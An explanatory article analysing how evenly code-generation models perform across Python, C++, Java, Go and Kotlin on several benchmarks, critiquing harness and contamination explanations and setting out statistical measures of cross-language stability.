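Nvidia's Nemotron model solves 64% of these problems in Python, so most of them are evidently within its ability. In Go, however, it scores lower than Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solves 27.5% in Python and 23.9% in Go. Increasing the randomness of sampling changes Nemotron's score in each language by less than two points.

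The contrast suggests that training a model to reason about code in Python doesn't automatically make it good at other languages. Ivanova and colleagues describe Nvidia's models as having had no explicit training in multiple languages. GPT-OSS-120B scores evenly across languages, but OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so any explanation is a guess. It is also unclear from the scores whether Nemotron writes bad Go or sometimes answers in Python instead.

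Counting the problems that each model solved at least once in ten runs separates inability from unreliability:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 87.0% | 86.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 84.0% | 76.3% | 74.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

With repeated attempts, Qwen's gap between Python and Go shrinks from 17 points to 3. Some of that narrowing is inevitable because scores bunch together near the top, but it does mean that Qwen can solve most of these problems in Go, even though it often fails on a given attempt. Nemotron's gap only shrinks from 53 points to 44, so more attempts don't make up for its weakness in Go.

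Ivanova and colleagues also conclude that models consistently do better in Python than in other languages. This is true on average, but the five models with the highest overall scores all did one or two points better in C++ than in Python. Across all 24 rows of results, the average is 4.3 points higher in Python than in C++. Leaving out two Nvidia models and two small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model reduces this gap to 1.1 points. Without those four models, the average gap between Python and Go falls from 15 points to 10, so they account for only part of it.

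### Gaps that the benchmark may have caused

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the strangest result, scoring 6.3% in JavaScript and 28.8% in TypeScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added, and JavaScript is one of the most common languages in public code. On all 1,055 problems the difference was even larger, 5.7% against 38.7%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 22.6% in JavaScript.

A shortage of training data can't explain this. The harness runs JavaScript with Node.js and TypeScript with Deno, which offer different ways of reading input. The 32B model's code may usually read input in a way that fails under Node.js. More randomness raises the model's JavaScript score from 6.3% to 10.0% but hardly changes its Python score, which would make sense if its code then occasionally read input another way. A fault in the harness could also be the cause, but it would have to affect this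 model far more than the smaller one in the same family.

Input handling could also explain part of the weakness in Go. In the converted LeetCode problem above, the first line is a list of unknown length. Python's `input()` reads exactly one line, but Go's `fmt.Scan` treats a line break like a space, so a program that uses it can't detect where the list ends. Go's `bufio.Scanner` can read line by line instead, but it fails on lines longer than 64 kilobytes unless the programmer enlarges its buffer. The problem allows up to 100,000 numbers of up to ten digits, or about a megabyte on one line, so a Go program with a correct algorithm could still fail the largest tests.

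Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 75.8% in C++, which also treats line breaks as spaces when it reads numbers, so the buffer is the more likely cause. If so, the effect should be concentrated in the LeetCode problems, since AtCoder normally gives a list's length before the list. The appendix charts each language's scores by site, which could be used to check this. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 69.9% shows that a model can handle the format in Go. Models that can't handle it have a real weakness, but their low scores are poor evidence of how well they would write a Go web service, which rarely reads numbers from a terminal.

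Ivanova and colleagues report more runtime errors in languages where programs have to parse their input explicitly, including Java, C# and Go. They warn that trouble with the input format could be mistaken for weak coding ability.

The prompt may favour Python as well. One instruction describes what should happen "when the python program runs", and according to the appendix, only the label on the code block changes for other languages. If so, a prompt asking for Go still refers to a Python program. A separate system message names the right language, so the two instructions would conflict, and a model trained mostly on Python seems more likely to follow the wrong one. The published prompts should show whether this happened or the appendix is just loosely worded.

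The six-second time limit is hardest on slow languages such as Python, so it can't explain Python's lead. Oddly, a complete test run took longer in Go than in Python, averaging 12 minutes 36 seconds against 11 minutes 38 seconds. Slow input might contribute to this too, because Go's `fmt.Scan` reads one byte at a time unless the programmer adds a buffer.

Old compilers are another possible cause of low scores. GPT-OSS-120B scores about the same in all five languages in the table, but it falls to 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. The other three GPT-OSS results are also lowest in these two languages. The appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, from 2016, and Mono for C#, although the main text gives .NET 8. A model that writes modern Scala would produce programs that this old compiler rejects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.3% in Scala, only four points below its Python score, so the compiler is no obstacle to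 a model that happens to write older code. Ivanova and colleagues attribute weak results in languages such as Scala to compilation complexity and smaller ecosystems, but they would need to repeat the test with a current compiler to rule out compiler age as the cause.

They checked whether their conversion had made the Python problems harder by comparing 17 of their Python scores with scores published elsewhere for the original benchmark. The average difference was about three points, and they concluded that the conversion adds no artificial difficulty. But 16 of the 17 scores were lower than the originals, by as much as 8.6 points, and random variation would not be so one-sided. A low randomness setting may explain some of the gap, since Qwen3-8B's Python score on the newest problems rose from 46.3% to 50.5% when the setting was higher. A small penalty from the text format would fit the pattern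 equally well.

### Is contamination worse in some languages?

If a model had seen many Python solutions to an old contest problem but no Kotlin ones, its Python score would be inflated, and part of the gap between the languages would reflect memory rather than skill. Ivanova and colleagues report evidence of such "language-specific contamination" in their abstract.

The main text doesn't support this claim. Its chart of scores by month averages all 12 languages, so it can't show a difference between them. The appendix charts each language separately, but the accompanying text says that scores decline over time in all of them and that this points to "systematic factors rather than language-specific issues". It offers contamination and harder problems as explanations but doesn't distinguish between them.

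Their tables allow a rough check. This one gives the number of points each model's score falls between the full benchmark, which includes many older problems, and the problems from February to May 2025:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 11.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.9 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 15.8 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
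| Seed-Coder-8B | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

All four models' scores fall more in Python than in Go or Kotlin, as they would if contamination were concentrated in Python. However, low scores have less room to fall. Nemotron's Go score fell by only 2.3 points, but that was a sixth of its original score, compared with a fifth in Python. And if many Go programs fail because they can't read the input, they will fail on easy old problems as well as hard new ones, which would also make the drop in Go smaller.

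A version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning scored 26.8% in Kotlin on problems from July 2024 to May 2025, but 35.9% on the newest problems from that period. Its Scala score also rose, from 19.7% to 25.7%, while its scores in the other ten languages fell or barely moved. Neither contamination nor rising difficulty would make a model better at newer problems in just two languages. Something about the Kotlin and Scala runs probably changed between the two sets of results, such as the compilers or a harness setting.

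If contamination were specific to Python, a model's Python score would drop suddenly on problems published after its training data ends, while its scores in other languages would not. Comparing models with different training cutoffs would separate this effect from changes in difficulty, because harder problems would lower every model's score regardless of its cutoff. Until someone does that analysis, language-specific contamination is plausible but unproven.

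Even the February to May 2025 results may be contaminated for some models. The paper's list of training cut-offs gives August 5, 2025 for GPT-OSS, which is later than all the test problems. OpenAI released the models that day, so it is probably not the real cut-off. The list has no date for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B. The training data of models released in 2026 could easily include these problems, so testing those models fairly requires newer problems.

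### Kotlin on easier problems

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation*, also used MBPP but converted its tests differently, using a language model to write a harness for each target language from the Python assertions. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 427 MBPP problems and 228 LeetCode problems in 17 languages.

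XL-CoGen has three stages. In Stage 1, the model writes the test harness, reasons about the problem and writes a program. If the tests fail, it decides whether the harness or the program is at fault and repairs the harness if necessary. In Stage 2, it solves the remaining problems in another language and translates the solutions. In Stage 3, it repairs programs that still fail.

The choice of column therefore matters when quoting their results. For Kotlin on MBPP, Gemini has 87.1% after Stage 1 and 98.4% after all three stages. Only the first figure says much about how well Gemini writes Kotlin directly. These are the Stage 1 scores for Python and the other recurring languages, where the detailed tables include them:

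| Model and benchmark | Python | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MBPP | 87.1% | 82.0% | 82.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP | 85.5% | – | – | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MBPP | 88.8% | – | – | 87.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LeetCode | 68.4% | 65.8% | 57.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, LeetCode | 73.2% | – | – | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LeetCode | 89.5% | – | – | 78.5% |

The detailed tables cover 11 languages per model: the five best, the five worst and one from the middle. Although some researchers class Kotlin as a long-tail language, it is among the five best for both DeepSeek and Gemini on MBPP, only 4.0 and 1.7 points behind Python, respectively.

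The gap is wider on the LeetCode problems, which are harder. Kotlin trails Python by 8.7 points with DeepSeek and by 11.0 with Gemini. GPT-4.1-mini's gap between Python and Go grows from 5.1 to 11.4 points, although its gap between Python and Java shrinks from 5.1 to 2.6. A benchmark of easy problems can therefore make a model look more stable across languages than it is.

Even the Stage 1 scores include the planning and the harness repairs, so they don't measure the model's unaided first attempts. On MBPP in Rust, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.1% without XL-CoGen and 77.0% after Stage 1. If Kotlin gained as much as Rust did, its score without XL-CoGen would be noticeably lower than the table suggests, and Python's might be too.

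When a model writes and repairs its own tests, a careless repair could make a test too lenient, and a poor harness can fail correct programs. There is some evidence of the second problem in Dart. With DeepSeek, the complete XL-CoGen system reached 71.9% in that language, while a rival system, MapCoder, reached 85.5% using tests that people had written and checked. Moumoula and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the difficulty of turning Python assertions into a Dart harness.

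## How cross-language stability is calculated

Researchers have no standard measure of cross-language stability, and the measures they use can rank the same models differently. Most examples here use Ivanova and colleagues' scores on the same contest problems in Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin. In the formulas, L is the number of languages, $p_\ell$ is a model's pass@1 in language ℓ, and $\bar{p}$ is the unweighted average of those L scores.

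### Measures of spread

The range is the best score minus the worst:

$$R = \max_\ell p_\ell - \min_\ell p_\ell$$

Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 75.8% in C++ and 56.7% in Go, so its range is 19.1 points. The range is easy to understand, but it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and adding a language can widen it but never narrow it. GPT-OSS-120B has a range of 2.4 points over these five languages and 18.2 over all twelve in the benchmark, because it scores only 54.1% in Scala.

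The standard deviation uses every language:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell}(p_\ell-\bar{p})^2}$$

Qwen's five scores average 69.6%. They differ from that average by +4.4 points in Python, +6.2 in C++, +4.3 in Java, −12.9 in Go and −1.9 in Kotlin. The squares of these differences add up to 246.3. Dividing by 4 gives 61.6, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 7.8 points. Go alone accounts for two thirds of the sum, because squaring gives large differences extra weight. The standard deviation also doesn't show the direction of the differences, so a model that is unusually good at one language can have the same standard deviation as one that is unusually bad at one.

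Some calculations divide by L instead of L − 1, which would give a standard deviation of 7.0 points for Qwen. Dividing by L measures the spread among only the languages tested, while dividing by L − 1 treats them as a sample and estimates the spread across a wider set. With five languages the two results differ by 12%, so a paper needs to specify which divisor it uses.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, s/p̄, which is 11.3% for Qwen. It makes sense if a five-point spread matters more to a model that averages 20% than to one that averages 80%. But its value depends on whether one counts successes or failures. For a model that solves 98% of problems in Python and 96% in Go, the coefficient of variation is 1.5% for success rates and 47% for failure rates. The second figure is closer to the experience of a Go programmer, who sees twice as many failures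 as a Python programmer.

### Measures that single out particular languages

The worst-language score is the lowest $p_\ell$. It suits someone who has to choose a model before knowing which language a project will use. However, one faulty test setup can determine it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's worst score is the suspicious 6.3% in JavaScript, and its next worst is 23.9%.

Another approach is to compare the average score in high-resource languages, H, with the average in less well-resourced ones, T:

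$$G = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\ell\in H}p_\ell - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\ell\in T}p_\ell$$

The tiers of Raihan and colleagues separate Go and Kotlin from the other three languages, and Qwen's average scores for the two groups differ by 12.4 points. This gap is useful for studying training data, but averaging can hide differences within a group. For example, Qwen scores 11 points higher in Kotlin than in Go.

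The ratio to Python is $p_\ell / p_{\text{Python}}$. Qwen's ratio is 0.77 for Go and 0.91 for Kotlin. These ratios show how far a published Python score carries over to another language. But an error in the Python score, such as one caused by contamination, affects every ratio.

The next table applies these measures to four models. The last row divides the average of the four other languages by the Python score.

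| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9% | 69.6% | 35.6% | 23.4% |
| Worst language | 69.9% | 56.7% | 11.5% | 22.1% |
| Range | 2.4 | 19.1 | 52.9 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 7.8 | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.3% | 11.3% | 60.3% | 6.8% |
| High tier minus medium tier | 0.8 | 12.4 | 35.4 | 1.1 |
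| Other languages ÷ Python | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 1.07 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen have nearly the same mean, but Qwen's standard deviation is almost nine times as large. The two models would look roughly equal on a leaderboard that gave only the mean.

The spread alone isn't enough either, because a model that solved nothing in any language would have a range and standard deviation of zero. Seed-Coder-8B is more stable than Qwen on every measure of spread in the table, but its best score is 26.0%, in Java, and Qwen's worst score is more than double that. Any report of stability therefore also needs a measure of how high the scores are, such as the mean or the worst-language score.

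The choice of languages can also change which model is more stable. DeepSeek-R1 has a coefficient of variation of 8.4% over these five languages, far above GPT-OSS-120B's 1.3%. Over all twelve, DeepSeek-R1 is more stable, at 6.0% against 8.7%. The order changes because of GPT-OSS-120B's scores in C# and Scala, which old compilers may partly explain.

### Rank correlation between languages

Rank correlation measures whether the order of the models stays the same from one language to another. Kendall's τ takes every pair of models and checks whether both languages put the same model ahead:

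$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

M is the number of models, C is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order in both languages, and D is the number ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a τ of −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The four models in the table form six pairs. Python and Go scores give opposite orders for two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen, and Nemotron and Seed-Coder, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. For all 24 rows of results from Ivanova and colleagues, τ is 0.78 between Python and C++ and 0.52 between Python and Go. Most of the difference between the Python and Go rankings comes from the same four Nvidia and DeepSeek models that widen the benchmark's average language gaps. Without them, τ between Python and Go rises to 0.81, so for most of these models, Python scores are a fairly good guide to the order in Go.

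Kendall's τ does not account for the size of the differences between models' scores. It falls when a group contains many models of similar ability, because small random differences in score can change their ranking.

Rua and colleagues tested whether noise explains why model rankings differ between languages. They ranked 13 models by the speed of their correct programs in each of seven languages and compared the rankings. The average τ was 0.50. They then shuffled the language labels within each problem, which removes any real effect of language but keeps the noise, and the average rose to 0.72. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The same test would work for rankings by pass@1.

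### Verdict consistency

Verdict consistency is the share of problems on which a model gets the same verdict in every language. With n problems, and $y_{i\ell}$ equal to 1 if the model solves problem i in language ℓ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_{i1}=y_{i2}=\dots=y_{iL}]$$

Without a result for each problem, the scores give only an upper limit on consistency, which is 100% minus the range of the scores. For a single run with Nemotron's average scores, that limit is 47%. For GPT-OSS-120B it is 97.6%, but the true figure could in principle be zero. Its failure rates in the five languages add up to 145%, which is enough for every problem to fail in at least one language.

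Failing a problem in every language counts as consistent, so a model that solves nothing gets 100%. One remedy is to exclude problems the model solves in no language. Results also depend on the number of languages. A model that solves 95% of problems in each language, with its failures scattered at random, would solve 90% of problems in both languages of a two-language test, but only 77% in all languages of a five-language test. The 89.7% that Rua and colleagues report for seven languages is therefore not comparable with a figure for two.

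### Standard errors

A benchmark contains only some of the problems it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and asks how much the score would vary from draw to draw. For pass-or-fail results from one run, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 85% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 78% to 92%. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error.

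Suppose a benchmark has 100 different tasks in each of five languages, and a model's true ability is 85% in all of them. Its scores would still have an average range of about 8 points, or nearly 12 points with twelve languages. The worst-language score also tends to be lower than the true minimum, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores.

Pooling languages requires care too. One run of Multi-LCB's 131 newest problems in all twelve languages gives 1,572 verdicts, but these are not 1,572 independent problems. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group:

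$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s})}$$

Here c is a cluster, which would be one problem in all its languages, $s_{ic}$ is the result for item i in that cluster, n is the total number of results, and $\bar{s}$ is their average. Miller's example is MGSM, a set of school maths questions translated into several human languages. On real model results, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary standard error.

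Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Paired tests for two languages

When two languages share the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect, so the difference is less uncertain than one would calculate from the two separate standard errors. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the two languages' results on each problem.

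Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

| | Passes in Go | Fails in Go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes in Python** | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| **Fails in Python** | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The model scores 82% in Python and 72% in Go. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5.9 points and a p-value of 0.09. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model were equally good at both languages, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

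McNemar's test ignores the 82 problems with matching verdicts, because they contain no evidence that one language is harder. It looks only at the 14 problems that the model solved just in Python (b) and the 4 it solved just in Go (c). If the languages were equally difficult, these 18 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is 0.03. For larger numbers, a common approximation is

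$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Pairing helps more when the verdicts in the two languages match more closely. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, we would expect the same two scores to produce about 23 problems solved only in Python and 13 solved only in Go. The p-value would then be about 0.13, and pairing would not help.

McNemar's test detects only a difference between the two scores. If 18 verdicts changed, nine in each direction, it would show no difference.

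McNemar's test also needs one pass-or-fail verdict per problem. With ten runs, each problem instead has a score between 0 and 1. Miller's paired formula handles this by taking the difference $d_i$ between the two languages on each problem:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

If both languages have the same standard error and their results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.

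Comparing five languages involves ten pairs, and comparing twelve involves 66, so some pairs will differ by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs of models at the usual 5% significance level produced at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations. In real results from six small models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, and three did afterwards.

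The same procedure can compare languages instead of models. It starts with one overall test of whether any of the languages differ, such as the Friedman test, and compares pairs of languages only if that test finds a difference. The Holm and Bonferroni corrections then require stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows.

### Variation between runs

A model's score also varies from run to run because its answers are partly random. Ivanova and colleagues print a ± figure after each score. For a single language, such as GPT-OSS-120B's 71.1 ± 2.1 in Python, this is apparently the standard deviation across ten runs. In the column for the average of all languages, the ± figure (as in 67.8 ± 5.9) is the standard deviation across the twelve languages, and only this one measures cross-language stability.

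Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

In this formula, x is a model's true success rate on a question, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question i, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten runs cut the standard error by 37%, and unlimited runs would cut it by only 42%. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

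The run figures also give a rough estimate of how often verdicts change by chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, they imply that two runs in the same language would disagree on about 17% of problems. Verdicts from one Python run and one Go run would therefore differ on many problems even if the language had no effect. Rua and colleagues generated only one answer per problem and language, so they can't separate the effect of language from chance. Running each language twice would show how often verdicts change when the language stays the same.

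Sometimes scores vary between runs more than chance can explain. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B scored 56.0 ± 12.4 in Python at low temperature. With 131 problems and independent answers, the standard deviation between runs should be at most about 4.3 points. At the two higher temperatures, the model scored around 63% with a standard deviation below 4, so something probably went wrong in one or more of the low-temperature runs.

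### Subtracting noise from the spread

Random error makes scores look more spread out than the underlying abilities are. If the errors in different languages are independent, their average variance can be subtracted from the observed variance:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{language}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell SE_\ell^2$$

With five languages, 100 separate tasks each and scores of around 85%, the error variance is 3.57², or 12.75. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, the corrected variance is 25 − 12.75 = 12.25, and the corrected standard deviation is 3.5. If the observed standard deviation is 3 points, the corrected variance is negative and is usually reported as zero, which means that no spread beyond noise was found. With so few tasks, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

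This version subtracts too much when all the languages use the same problems. The binomial standard error for GPT-OSS-120B on 131 problems is about 4 points, over four times the spread between its five scores, because most of that error shifts all five scores together. An estimate of stability on these particular problems should subtract only the noise between runs.

GPT-OSS-120B's standard deviations between runs are 2.1, 1.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.5 points. Their squares average 6.45, and averaging ten runs reduces this variance to 0.645. Subtracting that from the observed variance between languages, 0.81, leaves about 0.17, or a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about four fifths of GPT-OSS-120B's small variance between languages. Qwen's standard deviation stays at 7.8 points after the same correction.

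If Ivanova and colleagues had run GPT-OSS-120B only once in each language, the expected standard deviation would have been about 2.6 points instead of 0.9. Comparing that single-run figure with another model's ten-run figure would make GPT-OSS-120B look less stable than it is.

The correction doesn't show whether the same gaps between languages would appear on different problems. Some problems suit one language better than another, and a new set might have more or fewer of them. Accounting for this requires measuring how much the gaps vary from problem to problem.

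### Separating hard problems from weak languages

A statistical model can estimate these effects together. One version is

$$\ln\frac{P_{i\ell}}{1-P_{i\ell}} = \mu - d_i + b_\ell + g_{i\ell}$$

$P_{i\ell}$ is the probability that the code model solves problem i in language ℓ. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, μ is the overall level, $d_i$ is the difficulty of the problem, $b_\ell$ is the effect of the language, and $g_{i\ell}$ is the interaction between problem and language.

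A problem that is hard for the model in every language has a high $d_i$. A language that the model writes badly has a low $b_\ell$. If Go programs fail only when the input contains a very long line, as may happen on Multi-LCB, the effect belongs mainly in the interaction, $g_{i\ell}$. A model that is stable in the strictest sense has almost no variation in either $b_\ell$ or $g_{i\ell}$. A single run is not enough to distinguish the interaction from chance.

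Log-odds also reduce the distortion near 100%. A fall from 98% to 96% is 0.71 on this scale, while a fall from 52% to 50% is only 0.08. The first fall is intuitively larger because it doubles the failure rate.

Mandujano Reyes fits a simpler version of this formula directly to the scores, using code models in place of languages. His results show why the problem term is necessary. When he first included the subject of each question but not the question itself, the standard error for comparing two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

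Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, extends the idea to many code models at once. Its basic formula is

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-d_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of code model m, $d_i$ is again the difficulty of the problem, and $a_i$ is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating a separate ability for each model in each language makes it possible to study stability across languages. Because the method estimates difficulty, it can also compare models that attempted different sets of problems, if those sets overlap enough.

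If every Go task exists only in Go, no formula can determine whether a model's low Go score comes from harder tasks or from weaker ability in Go. Results from many models help only with relative comparisons. If one model's score falls 20 points from Python to Go and another's falls 5 on the same two sets of tasks, the first model is relatively weaker in Go, but how much of either fall is due to the tasks remains unknown.

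Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* page has data for this kind of analysis. It records whether 82 combinations of a code model and an agent (the software that lets the model work in a repository) resolved 2,078 real software issues, but only 33% of the possible results are present. The issues cover eight languages, including Python, Java, Go and C++ but not Kotlin.

Gaps in the data may seriously hinder comparisons between Python and the other languages. In the sample issues on the page, those from Python projects list agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent, while the others mostly list separate entries such as MopenHands and MSWE-agent. If this holds throughout, Python shares almost no entries with the other languages. An analyst would have to assume that OpenHands and MopenHands are equally capable when they use the same code model, or leave Python out. The page's overall ranking has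 the same weakness because it averages each entry's results over only the issues it attempted.

### Ways of averaging

Even the mean depends on a choice of weights. A weighted average is

$$\bar{p}_w = \sum_\ell w_\ell p_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1$$

Giving every language the same weight treats Kotlin and Python as equally important. Pooling all tasks weights each language by its number of tasks, which often reflects how easily the designers found tasks in that language. Pooling the tasks in *Beyond Pass Rate*, for example, would give Go one and a half times Python's weight.

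Weighting each language by its use estimates how well a model serves a typical programmer. The next table uses the 2025 TIOBE shares listed by Ivanova and colleagues, rescaled to add up to 100% over the five languages. Python gets 56% of the weight, C++ 20%, Java 18%, Go 4% and Kotlin 2%. The last two columns give the average for the languages in each resource tier.

| Model | Equal weights | TIOBE weights | High tier | Medium tier |
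|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.9% | 71.2% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.6% | 73.5% | 74.6% | 62.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 35.6% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 14.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 23.4% | 23.1% | 23.8% | 22.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B leads Qwen when all languages are weighted equally but trails it with TIOBE weights. Nemotron gains 17 points with TIOBE weights because its weakest languages, Go and Kotlin, together have only 6% of the weight. The TIOBE weights are only an illustration, but any weights that favour Python will have a similar effect.

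Raihan and colleagues argue for separate scores by tier because an overall mean can hide weakness in languages with less code. The tier columns show this weakness in Qwen and Nemotron.

For a company choosing a model, the most useful weights are the shares of its own work in each language. A team that writes half its code in Python and half in Go would calculate a weighted average of 70.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 65.4% for Qwen.

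## Tests of Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin on one online judge

EvoCodeBench (Zhang et al., February 2026) poses the same 100 problems in Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin. It submits every program to LeetCode, a practice site and online judge that compiles the program, runs it against hidden tests and returns a verdict. Using LeetCode avoids translating the tests into each language, but any quirk in its Kotlin set-up will lower the Kotlin scores.

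Two other benchmarks have almost the same name. Jia Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2024) had already used "EvoCodeBench" for a set of 275 Python tasks from 25 real repositories. GPT-4 solved at most 21% of those tasks. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 long tasks whose requirements change from round to round.

### How the test works

Zhang and colleagues collected 3,822 LeetCode problems and sampled 100 on a range of topics. They chose recent problems because models have probably seen solutions to older ones, but it isn't clear how recent the sample is. One example problem in the paper, number 2289, dates from 2022, but the paper doesn't say whether its examples belong to the 100.

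The prompt contains the problem statement, any images and LeetCode's starter code for the language, but no example solutions. The model must return its reasoning in one field and its program in another. In the main test, it gets one attempt. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so each score seems to come from a single program per problem.

Every attempt ends in one of eight outcomes. Six are LeetCode verdicts, the usual five plus one for exceeding the memory limit. The other two cover attempts that never reach LeetCode. A "timeout" means the model took too long to reply, and a "response error" means the harness couldn't find a valid program in the reply.

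These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 100. The last column compares Kotlin with the average of Python, C++ and Java.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin | Kotlin difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 78 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 84 | 83 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 75 | −7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79 | 78 | 81 | 73 | 82 | +2.7 |
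| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73 | 79 | 73 | 69 | 62 | −13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 44 | 42 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 | −11.7 |

### Do nearly all models get worse in Kotlin?

In Zhang and colleagues' table, four of the seven models drop by 7 to 13 points in Kotlin, and the other three stay within 3 points of their average. Gemini 3 Pro gets its best score in Kotlin. Zhang and colleagues say that nearly all the models do worse in Kotlin than in the high-resource languages, and they call this a structural gap, but these results don't support "nearly all".

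DeepSeek's drop is also misleading because most of it comes from a high Python score. The model solves 34 problems in Python but only 11 in C++ and Java. Without Python, its Kotlin and Go scores are both four points below the average. That leaves three models with a noticeable drop specific to Kotlin or, in Grok's case, to Kotlin and Go.

The comparison language matters for the strong models too, but in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Flash all do worse in Python than in C++ or Java. When Kotlin is compared with Python alone, GPT-5.2's drop shrinks from 10 points to 6, and Claude Opus does one point better in Kotlin than in Python. Speed may be part of the reason, since seven of GPT-5.2's Python programs exceed the time limit, compared with two of its C++ programs.

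Some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's results on Multi-LCB implied that two runs in the same language would disagree on about 17% of problems. If these seven models vary as much between runs, rerunning the test would typically move the figures in the last column by about 3.4 points. By that standard, the differences for Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro are indistinguishable from chance, Gemini 3 Flash's drop is borderline, and the drops for GPT-5.2 and Grok are probably real. This is only a rough guide, because the noise estimate comes from a different model and different problems.

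GPT-5.2 solved 91 problems in Java and 78 in Kotlin, so at most 22 can have passed only in Java and nine only in Kotlin. A paired test on that split, the least favourable possible, gives a p-value of about 0.03. This exaggerates the significance, because Java was chosen for the comparison as GPT-5.2's best language. For Gemini 3 Flash, the least favourable split gives a p-value of about 0.2, so its drop from Java to Kotlin could be noise.

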